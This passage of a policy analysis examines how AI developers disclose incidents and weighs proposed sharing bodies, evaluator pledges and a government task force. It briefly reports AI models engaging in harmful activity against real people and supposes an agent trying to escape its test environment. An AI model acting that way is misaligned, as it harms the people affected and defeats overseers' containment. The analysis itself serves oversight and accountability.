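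In the Medicare case, which involved Australia's public health insurance scheme, the government received notice 84 days after the event. The problem was discovered at some point in August, so it went unnoticed for at least 44 days, and the notice came 10 to 40 days after discovery. Even 10 days is twice the five days that Europe's voluntary code allows for reporting a serious security breach. The code may not apply to an incident of this kind, but it is a reasonable benchmark for how fast a developer can report.

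Most of the delay came from slow detection, which a sharing agreement cannot fix directly because members can only share what they have noticed. A partnership could still help by telling members what to look for. Government guidance of this kind helped a ninth telecoms company find Salt Typhoon in its network.

Some disclosures also came from outside the companies. In early August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity" against real people and organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

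There appears to be no public account of OpenAI or Anthropic using the Forum's channel to warn other members about these incidents. They may have done so privately, since the agreement covers models that act on their own. The Forum's May brief recommends voluntary sharing for near misses and other events too minor to require a report. It warns that companies will share less if doing so also triggers a legal duty to report the problem. The warning is plausible, given how lawyers reacted to the electricity ISAC's place inside a regulator. But a company could also use a private channel to avoid telling the people it had harmed, so a duty to notify them should not depend on what the company tells its rivals.

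Three incidents are too few to rank the companies. A ranking would also put honest companies at a disadvantage, since a developer that never looks for such incidents would have none to disclose. Still, the dates support the prediction that developers are slower to reveal their own failures than to warn about other people's. Researchers can also compare these dates with those of later incidents to see whether the delays are getting shorter.

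### Promises made after the incidents

The attack on Hugging Face led to several offers of cooperation. On 4 August, members of Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance published plans for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses. Under the draft principles, organisations affected by an incident would be told promptly, analysts would look for lessons rather than blame, and no single supplier could control the findings. The exchange could publish tests and detection rules for everyone to use.

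SAFE was only a proposal, open for comment, and the companies behind the best-known incidents did not belong to the alliance that drafted it. If it were put into practice, a company whose agent had tried and failed to leave its test environment could report what happened. Analysts could compare the report with others, notice that the same safeguard had failed elsewhere, and publish a test for it without naming anyone. This approach suits the problem well, and no other body has offered quite the same thing.

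Later that month OpenAI and Anthropic were among more than 100 organisations that signed an open letter on cyber defence. The letter calls on frontier developers to provide access to models, "significant funding", training and practical help. It does not commit any signatory to a sum of money or a deadline, so nobody could show that a signatory had broken its word.

The Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a small pilot with OpenAI on 3 September to help state and local governments use AI in their defences, working with the ISAC that already serves them. The pilot could help organisations that cannot afford specialists, but like Gold Eagle, it concerns other people's security rather than OpenAI's own.

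The pledges on outside evaluators concern the developers' own conduct more directly. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to accepting them whether or not others did. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match this. A matching promise reduces the competitive disadvantage of being open, because neither company has to admit outsiders while its closest rival keeps them out. The value of these pledges will depend on whether the evaluators can see failures as they happen, publish without permission and keep their positions after an unwelcome report.

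### What each proposal would add

The frontier AI sector already has few firms and plenty of industry bodies. It lacks a strong regulatory backstop, a reliable way for companies to see how well others protect themselves, and a settled relationship with the government. Rivalry also makes it riskier for companies to be candid. The table gives a judgement of what each proposal would supply.

| Proposal | Status in early October 2026 | What it would supply | What would still be missing |
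|---|---|---|---|
| ISAC for AI | Planned since July 2025 | A route for warnings between developers, government and other sectors | Pressure to report failures |
| AI threat fusion centre | An argument by outside specialists | Better knowledge of shared threats, including secret ones | Pressure to fix weaknesses |
| SAFE | Draft open for comment | Lessons from incidents and near misses | The developers with the most to report |
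| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 | Common standards and approved auditors | A regulator behind it |
| Outside evaluators | Pledged by Anthropic and OpenAI | Independent sight of each company's failures | Companies that make no pledge |
| Antitrust guidance | Requested | A lower legal cost of sharing | A motive to share |

The most ambitious plan for sharing threat information is a fusion centre, where people from different organisations combine what they know. Hersman's case for one rests mainly on biological weapons. Cyberattacks are common, and defenders already have ways to exchange warnings about them. Attempts to make a biological weapon with AI's help are rare, and most of what governments know about the people who might try is secret. A developer may see a customer ask a worrying series of questions without knowing that an intelligence agency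 is watching the customer's group, and the agency may not know that the group uses a chatbot.

Hersman cites two other organizations that have reached similar conclusions. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants a single federal point for AI risk information, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues for sharing intelligence with developers. The electricity sector's CRISP is a working example, since its analysts compare utilities' data with classified information.

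Meserole takes the opposite view on institutions. He told Congress in June that policymakers should strengthen existing channels rather than create new ones, because trusted relationships take time to build. He runs one of those channels, but he has a point, since a developer already deals with the Forum, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and perhaps Gold Eagle. Whether new institutions are needed depends on whether the existing channels can carry secret intelligence. The Forum's agreement covers biological threats, but so far only companies take part in its exchange. In May the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments. Hersman says no established mechanism links government and industry on these threats. Adding staff with security clearances and a government link to an existing body might therefore satisfy both.

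Whoever hosts the centre, developers will ask whether other participants can take their models offline. FS-ISAC kept bank examiners out of its channels for much the same reason. The June order makes that separation harder for AI, because the NSA would be a natural source of secret warnings but its director also decides which models the government's review should cover.

Stan reports that the planned Standards Authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Nobody has said what it could do to a company that failed to meet them. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the companies began their discussions before Amodei's public call, so they were not simply reacting to it. According to Stan, they first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft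 executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The companies seem to have understood that they needed a regulator behind them but gone ahead without one.

On 4 October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA has no visible part in it. The force could give developers the single point of contact that several of these proposals call for. Without CISA, it would need another source for the experience the government has built since 1998 in working with ISACs and sector councils.
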